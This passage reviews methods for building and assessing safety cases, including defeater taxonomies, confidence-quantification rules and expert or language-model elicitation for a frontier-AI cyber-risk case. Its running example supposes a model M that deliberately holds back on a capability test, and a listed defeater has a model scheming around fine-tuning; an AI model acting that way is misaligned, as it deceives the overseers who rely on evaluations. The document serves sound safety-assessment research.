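A rule that the developer must resolve every defeater covers only the defeaters that someone has found. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to make the search for defeaters more systematic in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They looked through literature from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that included defeaters, and added their own arguments about small drones. This produced only six safety arguments from ten papers. Many of the papers they found contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters.

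Two of the researchers independently labelled the defeaters and then agreed on seven categories:

- logical fallacies, such as assuming the conclusion
- contextual problems, such as stronger wind than expected
- invalid evidence, such as tests that left out turbulence
- faulty requirements
- structural weaknesses, such as having no backup transmitter
- adversarial action, such as deliberate jamming
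- uncertainty, including dangers that nobody has thought of

The researchers applied the categories to one new case, a system that authorises drone flights, and left user studies for later. The list could remind a reviewer of neglected problems, but it is based on only six arguments, and its categories overlap. A model that deliberately underperforms in a test, for example, would be both an adversary and a source of invalid evidence. The categories also come from physical systems such as drones, and none of the published examples resembles such a model.

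Once someone has found a defeater, others need to understand it, perhaps years later. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) derives 16 criteria for good documentation from a review of 46 papers and turns them into a form. It has fields for what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how the developer has responded, any disagreements between reviewers, and any risks that remain.

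They filled in cards for a drone and for a circuit made of DNA, and published twelve more covering seven systems. The drone's safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors would help it detect other aircraft more reliably. Filling in the card revealed that badly calibrated sensors can make the same mistake, so combining them amplifies the error. Some defeaters in the literature are much less specific, amounting to little more than "unless it doesn't work".

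This shows that the form's designers can use it, but not that it helps reviewers find more faults or make better decisions. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run a user study. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many harmless objections and leaves out the serious ones to make a case look robust. M's reviewer could learn from a card for D1 who raised the suspicion and how the developer answered it, but a stack of well-completed cards could still omit B1. Letting outside reviewers add their own cards would be a better safeguard than lengthening the form. Those reviewers would also need a way to decide which objections to investigate first.

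Yuan, Kelly and Xu model the review of a safety argument as a dialogue in which participants propose parts of the argument and scrutinise them. In related work, Yuan and Kelly pair common patterns of reasoning with questions that test whether an argument is plausible. For A2, a reviewer might ask whether the specialists had seen M's score before giving their opinion. Unlike a blank space for comments, the questions direct a reviewer to weaknesses typical of that kind of argument. They work less well for objections that fit no familiar pattern.

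### Whether formality is worth its cost

Patrick Graydon, a NASA researcher, surveyed proposals for writing assurance arguments in formal logic in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015). He found it unclear whether formalisation improves the arguments at all, or enough to justify its cost. It could also limit the audience to people who can read formal logic. For M, that might exclude the biologists or security specialists best placed to notice that the test measured the wrong thing.

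Rushby's examples support part of this criticism. A computer can reliably detect that "Socrates is dead" does not follow from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man". But if the second premise is changed to "Spiderman is a man", it will accept the conclusion that Spiderman is mortal, because the reasoning is valid and only someone who knows about Spiderman can object to the premise. Most of the disagreements about M are also about premises, such as whether M held back or whether the tasks represent the real danger, and logic cannot settle them.

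The best argument for having a computer check a safety case's logic is that computers and people are good at finding different errors. Rushby notes that when reviewers looked for fallacies in real safety arguments, different reviewers found different ones, so human review is an unreliable way to catch faulty logic. If a computer checks the logic, reviewers can concentrate on the premises.

Assurance 2.0 also limits the effort required. It keeps claims in ordinary language and permits only five types of step, so checking the logic mostly means checking that the pieces connect. The biologist can still read the case and attach a defeater, while the software works out which other claims that defeater puts in doubt. This tracking is useful with 18 defeaters, some of which affect several parts of a case. But it is a more modest benefit than proving that a system is safe, and a well-designed database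 could provide much of it.

An experiment could measure the benefit by planting errors in a safety case and comparing how many of them reviewers find with and without the formal version. Barrett and colleagues have designed, but not yet run, a similar test in which an expert hides an error in the RobotCorp case and the decision-maker has to find it.

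## Twelve ways to compute confidence, their counterexamples and a reply

Even after a developer has resolved every recorded defeater, a board may want to know how likely the safety case is to be right. Safety engineers use "confidence" for an assessor's subjective probability that a claim in the case is true. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed methods for computing confidence in the main claim from judgements about individual pieces of evidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these methods and found no good reason to rely on any of them when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) replied in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* with a method that they say avoids the earlier methods' problems.

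### A test of twelve methods

Five of the methods use Bayesian networks, and one takes weighted averages. The other six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, which distingu

ish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Most of the inventors supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, reproduced these examples and then changed some inputs in ways that should have had an obvious effect. They kept the inventors' own formulas and weights where they could, so that nobody could dismiss a strange result as a misuse of the method.

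They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve. Of the other three papers, two contained no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example whose statements they did not understand well enough to vary.

A counterexample does not show that a method usually fails, but Graydon and Holloway argue that the inventors have to show that it usually works. Only two of the teams had tried to test this on people. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed simple arguments, but the researchers used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to measure its accuracy. The other team surveyed 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about its method. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and none disagreed, but they had no data on its accuracy.

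### Averages that hide a missing proof

Several methods average the support for different hazards, so strong evidence about most of them can hide a lack of evidence about one. Graydon and Holloway applied a method by Ayoub and colleagues to a system with 21 hazards, all well covered, and got a score of 0.801 for the claim that the engineers had dealt with every hazard. They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so that the proof about one hazard no longer showed what it was meant to show. The score for that proof fell from 0.80 to 0.05, but the overall score fell only to 0.765, even though the neglected hazard could still kill someone.

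Bloomfield and Rushby restate the problem as a claim with 20 subclaims, where confidence is high in 19 and very low in one. If confidence is 95% in each of the 19 and 5% in the other, the average is 90.5%.

A network by Denney, Pai and Habli has a similar weakness. Their example concerns a probe that measures an aircraft's airspeed. When Graydon and Holloway assumed the probe was known to fail more often than the safety case allowed, the most likely level of confidence in the main claim fell only from "high" to "medium".

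Averages also depend on how engineers divide the hazards. Shuichiro Yamamoto's method rates claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). In Graydon and Holloway's example, the engineers have fully dealt with nine hazards, but the engineer responsible for the tenth thinks it probably remains a danger. The system scores 1.85, close to the maximum. If the engineers describe the nine hazards as one broad hazard, the score falls to 1.25, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

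The simplest version of this objection has two subclaims, with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. A developer could therefore improve its result by describing its best evidence in more detail.

Graydon and Holloway report that merging 19 of the 21 hazards into one lowers the score under Ayoub and colleagues' method from 0.765 to 0.079, but they appear to have divided by 21 when only three hazards remained. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still a large drop given that only the labels changed.

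### Other ways to get an implausible answer

Multiplying confidence instead of averaging it causes the opposite problem. Under one of Cyra and Górski's rules, an assessor who was certain about four hazards, had very high confidence about thirteen and high confidence about the other three ended up with very low confidence that the system was safe. The verdict was the same when the assessor had almost no evidence about one hazard and was certain about the other nineteen, so a board could not use it to tell ordinary imperfection from a serious gap.

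In a Bayesian network by Zhao and colleagues, doubt about whether the engineers found all the hazards barely changes the confidence that the system is safe. That confidence is 89.996% with 99.9% confidence that the hazard list is complete, and 86.404% with only 0.1%. The cause is a table in the network that gives the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues called the numbers in that table "very arbitrary".

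Other methods fail because they require assessors to answer the wrong questions. A checklist by Nair and colleagues includes the question of whether there is information about the competence of the people who compiled a hazard log. The answer would be "yes" even if the log was compiled by two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. In a network from the European SERENE project, the assessor describes how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. The network therefore gives the same result for a system whose worst failure is extremely rare and one whose worst failure is its most common, although the second would do about a million times as much harm on average.

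Few of the papers specify how much confidence is enough, so if a method returns 80%, the reader usually cannot tell whether that counts as sufficient or worryingly low. The methods for graded strength have the same gap.

### From multiplying confidence to removing concerns

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend two simple rules for Assurance 2.0. The first multiplied together the confidence in each subclaim. The second added up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence, and subtracted the total from 1. With 20 subclaims at 99% each, the first rule gives 82% and the second gives 80%. With 100 such subclaims, they give 37% and 0%.

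They no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both lower confidence at every level of the argument, so the top claim always ends up with a very low figure. Both also largely ignore how the argument works. For example, two independent tests of the same claim should make an assessor more confident than one test, but multiplying lowers the confidence figure.

The new method starts from all the ways a claim could be false, which Bloomfield and Rushby call concerns. Each concern has a probability, and the subclaims remove some of the concerns. If the subclaims remove concerns with a total probability of 95%, confidence in the claim is 95%. The assessor therefore has to decide which concerns each subclaim removes and how much they overlap.

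The main example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing supports one subclaim with 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, supports another with 90%. A concern survives only if both methods miss it. If they fail independently, the product-of-doubts rule multiplies the two doubts, leaving 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5%.

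The independence of the two methods is a sideclaim, and the assessor multiplies the combined confidence of 99.5% by the confidence in that sideclaim. If the latter is 90%, the result is about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diverse evidence adds little when the sideclaim is weak, but 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This drop makes little sense, because the test results are as good as before. If the assessor instead relies on testing alone when the methods are not independent, confidence is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

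Hazards need a different calculation, because evidence about one usually does not affect concerns about the others. The assessor divides the concerns into separate parts, gives each part a weight and takes the weighted sum of the confidence in each part's subclaim. Suppose 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted sum is 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

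In what Bloomfield and Rushby call the cumulative case, each subclaim depends on the success of those before it. They take an example from an AI safety case, in which a company must detect a new kind of cyberattack, revise its safety case and then take the model offline, all within a week. The estimates are 48% for detection, 81% for revision given detection, and 56% for removal given both. All three steps must succeed, so the old product rule is exactly right here and gives a confidence of 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%.

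The choice of rule can matter more than the numbers that go into it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the rules to three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the previous ones (89% and 95% for the later steps) | Conditional chain | 76.1% |
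| They cover separate, equally important parts | Average | 85% |
| They cover separate parts weighted 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted sum | 86.5% |
| They overlap completely | Highest confidence | 90% |
| They remove the same kinds of concern independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

A developer and a reviewer who agree on the three inputs could therefore report 99.7% and 55%. They would at least know that they disagree about how the evidence fits together, and could investigate that.

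### When the overlap is unknown

An assessor who does not know how much two pieces of evidence overlap can still calculate limits on the combined confidence, called Fréchet bounds. If two subclaims each remove 49% of the concerns, they might remove exactly the same ones, leaving confidence at 49%, or entirely different ones, raising it to 98%. The product-of-doubts rule gives 74%, but it assumes the subclaims are independent.

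The sum-of-doubts rule is also a Fréchet bound. It gives the lowest possible probability that several claims are all true, however they depend on one another. This makes it safe to use when their dependence is unknown, but for the same reason its result is often too low to be useful.

In the dispute over model M, suppose the test score (A1) removes 80% of the concerns about S, the claim that M is below the threshold, and the survey of specialists (A2) removes 50%. If the two were independent, confidence in S would be 90%. If the specialists relied on the test score, the survey may remove no further concerns, and confidence stays at 80%. Finding out what the specialists had read before answering would help more than arguing over whether the survey removes 50% or 60% of the concerns.

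The bounds cover only uncertainty about overlap. They do not allow for the possibility that M held back, which would make the 80% itself too high.

### Bayesian networks for complicated dependence

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network when the subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways. In their example, engineers test a program with an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is correct. A mistake in the specification can make both the program and the oracle wrong, so passing the tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

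Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect program would pass the tests 33% of the time, and that first requiring the specification to be easy to test would reduce this to 13%. The probabilities they print give about 14% and 8%. With either set of figures, the network shows that the oracle, whose soundness was merely assumed in the original safety argument, is a weak point. They admit that they invented the probabilities, and they value the exercise mainly because it makes engineers think about the connections.

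A small network can also represent the suspicion that M held back. Suppose an assessor initially thinks M is equally likely to be above or below the threshold. A score of about 30% has a 50% chance if M is below the threshold, a 2% chance if M is above it and does its best, and a 50% chance if M is above it and holds back. If holding back is impossible, the score raises confidence in S to 96%. Confidence rises to only 81% if a model above the threshold would hold back 20% of the time, and to 62% if it would do so 60% of the time.

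The suspicion gradually reduces the value of the test, as it does under DF-QuAD. The network also shows that the parties need to estimate how often a *capable* model would hold back, which is a different question from whether M did.

Software cannot build such a network from a safety argument, because the argument graph shows which claims support which but omits common causes such as the faulty specification. Denney, Pai and Habli tried an automatic translation, and Bloomfield and Rushby object that the resulting network has the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main advantage. A network drawn by hand will also omit a weakness shared by two tests if nobody has noticed it.

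### The reply to the counterexamples

Assurance 2.0 separates logic from probability. Assessors first resolve the defeaters and check that the argument is sound, and only then calculate confidence. Most of Bloomfield and Rushby's answers to Graydon and Holloway depend on this order.

They concede that their own averaging rule would let 19 strong subclaims hide a weak one. But they answer that nobody would have judged the weak subclaim true, so the engineers would have had to repair the argument before calculating confidence. The same answer applies to evidence against safety that an average would obscure.

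However, they do not specify how much confidence an assessor needs before judging a claim true. In their cyberattack example, they calculate with a subclaim that has 48% confidence, which makes it more likely to be false than true. If 48% is enough to count as true, the check would miss many weak subclaims, and if it is not, they should not have done the calculation.

They dismiss the objection about splitting one subclaim into ten as contrived. They say real arguments divide naturally into parts, and ten small test campaigns would each inspire less confidence than one large one. That may be true of test campaigns, but an engineer who has eliminated a hazard completely can describe it as ten smaller hazards and be just as confident about each. Their weighted rule is a better answer. If the original two subclaims each carry half the weight, the ten new ones should share the half that belonged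 to the subclaim they replace, and the result stays at 72.5%. The developer then has to justify the weights rather than simply count subclaims.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept the criticism of multiplying many small doubts, which is one reason they dropped the product rule. They still recommend it as an extra check, because a low product can be a sign of a weak subclaim or an argument with very many parts.

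Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on the hazard list is the most convincing because it depends less on the earlier check. They treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the other subclaims by confidence in it. If confidence in the other subclaims is 90%, a list at 99.9% gives 89.9% and a list at 85% gives 76.5%. Graydon and Holloway's pessimistic value of 0.1% would give 0.09%. Bloomfield and Rushby misquote that value as 0.01%, which would give 0.009%. Either result is low enough to show the problem, though they would already have rejected such an argument as unsound.

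Assurance 2.0 requires an argument to be sound before anyone calculates confidence in it, which is the main difficulty for a disputed safety case. Under this rule, M's developer and reviewer cannot calculate confidence in S until they settle whether M held back and whether the outside team's result refutes S. If the developer decides both points on its own and reports 95% confidence, the reviewer can reject the figure without disputing the arithmetic.

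Bloomfield and Rushby intend the numbers for narrower purposes, such as comparing two arguments or deciding which part of a case needs more work. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on their older rules, rejects using probabilistic doubt for overall decisions. The new method could help M's developer decide whether to spend its budget on another survey or a better test. But the method has not passed the kind of test Graydon and Holloway asked for, because answering their counterexamples does not show that assessors who use it reach accurate results.

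### Carrying disbelief through the graph

Assessors can use other methods while the parties still disagree. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose a noisy sensor reports that a signal light is either red or yellow. The assessor might assign 0.7 to "red or yellow" and the remaining 0.3 to "red, yellow or green". Belief in red is then 0, because no evidence supports red specifically, but its plausibility is 1, because no evidence rules it out.

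Audun Jøsang's subjective logic expresses a similar idea as an opinion with three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A single probability of 50% could represent either fifty successes and fifty failures or no evidence at all. In subjective logic, the first gives belief and disbelief of almost 0.5 each, and the second gives an uncertainty of 1.

Suppose a reviewer considers M's test score alone and assigns 0.6 to belief in S, leaving 0.4 uncertain. Considering the outside team's result alone, the reviewer assigns 0.5 to disbelief and leaves 0.5 uncertain. Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards the part where the two sources contradict each other and scales up the rest. This gives 0.43 belief, 0.29 disbelief and 0.29 uncertainty. Jøsang's rule for combining independent evidence gives the same result here. The reviewer can state this opinion without first deciding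 which test to believe.

But conflict low in the graph can disappear higher up. One example of Duan and colleagues' subjective-logic method concerns an airport X-ray machine that relies on its software and a timer interlock to prevent excessive radiation. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a formal proof strongly supported the software and a failed test strongly contradicted it. Belief and disbelief in the software were both 0.49, yet belief that the machine was safe was 0.90.

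This is because the method combined the software and the interlock with "or", as though either would be enough. That would be sensible if the interlock stopped every overdose, but the main claim was that the engineers had eliminated all causes of excessive radiation. If both parts have to work, belief is only about 0.4. Even if the "or" is correct, Graydon and Holloway would want engineers to find out why the test failed, and engineers who see a reassuring 0.90 might decide not to.

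*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) makes such choices explicit. An assessor using its method has to say whether subclaims are all required, are alternatives, or are several sources of evidence for the same claim, and each relationship has its own rule. Every step in the argument also requires two opinions, one on how far the conclusion follows if the premise is true and one on what to think of the conclusion if the premise is false.

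Their example is a system with two hazards. The evidence about the first has a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The second has two alternative safeguards. The evidence about one has a belief of 0.8 and a disbelief of 0.1, and the evidence about the other has a belief of 0.6 and a disbelief of 0.3. Each inference adds a little uncertainty, with a belief of 0.95 that the conclusion follows. The final opinion on the system's safety has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with perfect evidence, the uncertainty in the inferences would limit belief to 0.86.

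The example requires both hazards to be dealt with, so strong evidence about one cannot make up for a failure on the other. This avoids the worst problem with averages, but long lists of hazards will still lower belief, as they did in Cyra and Górski's method. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that several of their rules assume independent evidence, which is often unrealistic when different measurements use the same dataset or AI model. They have a rule for dependent evidence, but the assessor has to know when to use it. Collecting two opinions for every step would also be a lot of work in a large safety case.

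Bloomfield and Rushby object that these methods assess logic, objections and strength in one calculation. They accept that Dempster-Shafer theory might help to assess evidence, but consider it unsuitable for the reasoning built on it. Their objection is a good reason not to approve M on the basis of a belief of 0.74, but a weaker reason not to use the method during the dispute, when nobody can yet call the argument sound and the parties need to know which disagreements affect the result most.

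### Words in place of probabilities

Engineers may also doubt that a single number can express a nuanced judgement. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) introduced a small programming language that lets assessors use words instead. Its nine suggested levels of belief range from "reject" to "certain". Each level is a fuzzy set, so a judgement can belong partly to one level and partly to the next.

The assessor assigns a level of belief to each piece of evidence and writes an expression at each higher claim that determines how belief passes upwards. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes two ready-made expressions. #MIN takes the lowest level among the subclaims, and #FUSE takes roughly their average. If 19 subclaims have a high level and one has a low level, #MIN gives the low level, while #FUSE gives a level close to the high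 one, which hides the weak subclaim. #MIN also gives the same answer if the engineers divide a hazard into ten parts, as long as they believe equally in each part. But it doesn't add doubts together, so a hundred small doubts lower the result no more than one does.

Because the expressions are part of the safety case, M's reviewer could see that the developer chose #FUSE and ask why. The reviewer would still have to persuade the developer to change it, and they might mean different things by "high".

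According to *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* (Diemert, 2026), Certus can also represent defeaters and update belief while a system is in use. M's developer could write an expression that automatically lowers belief in A1 if monitoring finds that M performs much better in everyday work than in tests.

Diemert evaluated Certus with a case study and analyses of properties such as its stability, its sensitivity and how well it handles large cases. Graydon and Holloway had suggested harder tests, which check whether different assessors reach similar levels of confidence in the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher confidence have fewer accidents. The last test would be especially difficult for AI because companies would have to keep records for years while the models went out of use.

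## A cyber safety case: asking experts and language models for the numbers

Every method for computing confidence needs numbers as input. There are no statistics for a claim such as "the company would take the model offline within a day", so assessors have to ask experts or, more recently, language models for estimates. Researchers have tried both on a safety case about cyberattacks.

### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

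Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They break this claim into narrower ones until test results can support them:

1. Divide cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Nobody can test for novel attacks in advance, so the developer undertakes to watch for them, revise the safety case and, if necessary, take the model offline.
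2. For conventional attacks, describe the ways harm could happen. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical person without security expertise who looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
3. Choose proxy tasks, which are security puzzles that require similar skills, and work out what score a more skilled attacker would get.
4. Test the model and show that it does not raise the less skilled attacker to that score.

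Each step has sideclaims. In the second step, the developer may examine only the easiest kinds of attack, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning would fail if a model helped experts more than beginners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack and found no consistent relationship between the attacker's skill and how much AI helped. Most of their estimates came from a language model, so this is weak evidence, but it gives a reviewer a reason to ask for tests with skilled users too.

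Goemans and colleagues kept the top claim qualitative because they thought tying test scores to a numerical risk would suggest a rigour that did not exist. They also noted that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggested that later work attach probabilities to the claims.

### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took up that suggestion in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a study that predates the RobotCorp case. They chose the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts give estimates and reasons independently, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. The team had neither the time nor the contacts to recruit people, so it ran the whole procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

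1. The program creates 50 copies of the model and gives each one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.
2. Each copy reads a description of the question and gives a probability. A high randomness setting makes the answers vary.
3. The program calculates the average and the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, it stops. Otherwise it sends all the copies a summary and asks again, for up to five rounds.
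4. The final figure is a weighted average, in which copies whose answers changed less between rounds count for more.

The last step is odd because it gives more weight to copies that ignore the feedback, even though a Delphi study has several rounds so that experts can change their minds.

Barrett and colleagues compared the method with human forecasters on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the human forecasters had seen months of news that it had not. But calibration does not measure how well forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers had been "yes", a panel that gave 40% for every question would have been perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts would not have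 shown which events were more likely.

The team then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to be sustained, and ran the procedure ten times:

| Defeater | Average estimate | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay secret | 69% | 5 |
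| Evaluators under pressure may choose tasks that suit the developer | 66% | 4 |
| Combined scores miss real abilities | 68% | 5 |
| Evaluators cannot see all the ways others enhance models | 62% | 7 |
| Attackers have better data for training the model | 73% | 4 |
| The model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Taken literally, these figures badly undermine the safety case. One defeater alone has a 73% chance of holding, so the chance that none holds is at most 27%, however much the defeaters overlap. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the case would remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

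The figures are hard to interpret, though. The 71% for "New kinds of attack may outpace monitoring" could be the chance that this will happen or the chance that it is possible. The claim also lacks an answer that someone can look up later, as they can for a Metaculus question. Success on Metaculus questions is therefore limited evidence of success on claims like this one.

The estimates are also too coarse for the calculation they are meant for. Barrett and colleagues worked through the fragment that Bloomfield and Rushby later used as an example, about taking a model offline within a week of a new kind of attack. Under the simple rules for combining confidence, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each of seven inputs to be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim. With 98% confidence in each input, confidence in the main claim would be only about 87%. The panel's estimates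 varied by 4 to 7 points between runs. That variation might shrink near 100%, but nobody has shown that the estimates are precise enough to distinguish 98% from 99.3%.

### Which doubts to tackle first, and what to tell executives

A developer with many defeaters and few staff has to decide where to start. Barrett and colleagues would begin with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest by a score:

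(*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) ÷ (*w*₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that the defeater is sustained, and impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the defeater were refuted. The team chooses the three weights. In the paper's example, the doubt that monitoring would catch a new attack in time has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The doubt that executives would follow the shutdown procedure has values of 0.65, 0.03 and 0.8. With every weight set to 1, the scores are 1.38 and 0.85, so the team investigates monitoring first.

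The formula has two faults. It adds probability and impact, so a defeater with no impact, a probability of 0.9 and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank above both. Barrett and colleagues want a team with few resources to be able to give effort more weight, but raising *w*₃ never changes the ranking because it divides every score by the same amount. Squaring the effort would work better.

The earlier steps are more useful. In the dispute over model M, they would rank the suspicion that M held back near the top of the list, because it challenges the inference from the test score (A1) to the claim that M is below the threshold (S). If the suspicion proved correct, the developer would have to rebuild that part of the argument, and any time already spent refining it would have been wasted.

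For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. In their mock-up the numerical confidence is low, which they expect would prompt questions. A short text should define terms such as "unacceptable risk", for instance as a given probability of losing more than a given sum. The company should also have people who did not design the diagram test it on its intended audience.

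They also advise describing a risk as a 10% chance of harm rather than a 90% chance of no harm, because positive wording can encourage people to take risks. This suits a policy of presuming a model unsafe, but it pushes the decision toward caution. A board that also wants to weigh the risk of delay should probably see both versions.

### How far human experts agree

Barrett and colleagues expect developers to keep using human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models. Consulting experts is slow, and a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (2026). Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts for their study of cyberattacks, and nine agreed to take part. A single attack scenario could require each expert to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds.

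The experts used the IDEA protocol, a version of Delphi with a discussion between the rounds. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and then their confidence that the true value lies within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this sequence is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Even so, experts disagree a great deal. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two panels estimated an attacker's chance of succeeding at one step of an attack with help from AI models of increasing ability. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. In the later study by Murray and colleagues, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

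Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range. For each expert, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between how far the estimates were from the other experts' and how wide the ranges were. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. They don't show whether the group as a whole was right, since nobody knows the true values.

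Roger Cooke's method addresses that problem by adding calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. Each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the truth about 90% of the time, and badly calibrated experts may get none.

M's reviewer could use this method to improve the survey of specialists (A2). The calibration questions might ask how much the scores of earlier models rose when outside teams gave them better tools. A specialist who consistently underestimated the rise would have little influence on the verdict. However, someone who understands older models may be wrong about a new one. The weighting may also make little difference to the result. A 2019 study used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Lorenz and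 Fritz report that, for 2050 under strong warming, the study's weighted median was close to the result of weighting the experts equally.

### Past results and pairwise comparison

Past evaluation results are a limited source of weights, though they might seem more objective. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who considered benchmark scores useful for showing that an ability exists, but not for showing how likely or harmful its use would be. Records of real attacks have other gaps. Developers may not report failures, and public databases of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to tell what they could do without it.

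Pairwise comparison is less demanding for assessors, who say which of two arguments is stronger. A statistical model then turns many such choices into weights. Murray and colleagues used a similar method to rank test tasks by difficulty. They had a language model repeatedly pick the easiest or the hardest remaining task, then combined the resulting lists with two other rankings.

However, comparisons determine only the relative strength of arguments. Suppose assessors prefer A1 to B1 (the outside team's result) three times out of four. In the usual statistical model, A1's weight is three times B1's, which fits weights of 0.6 and 0.2 as well as 0.3 and 0.1. With the settings used for M (a minimum strength of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2), the first pair meets the Carneades standard of clear and convincing evidence and the second does not. Someone still has to decide the absolute strength of one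 of the arguments.

### How well language models estimate

Lorenz and Fritz ran the most thorough test so far of language models as estimators. They gave panels of five personas the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score, and asked the panels to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

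The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Most of their accuracy came from knowing which agents they were assessing. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between estimates and true scores on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22. M is new, so a panel asked about it would have to rely on the briefing. On another benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents the panel had seen, which is the normal situation for a safety case about a company's most capable model.

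Comparisons between the models' estimates and people's gave mixed results. On the question about help from AI models, GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5 points, less than the two human panels differed from each other, while Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the risk model, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times Sonnet's. Some of Sonnet's estimates also fell when the attacker had a more capable AI, even though that AI could do everything the weaker one could.

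### Fifty answers from one model

The 50 experts on Barrett and colleagues' panel are the same model in different roles, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 50 estimates reduces the error about as much as averaging the estimates of two independent experts.

Lorenz and Fritz found that the choice of model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model gave estimates 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the panels saw a summary of the first round, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Consensus within one model's panel is therefore poor evidence that the estimate is right. They recommend treating the first-round spread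 and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty.

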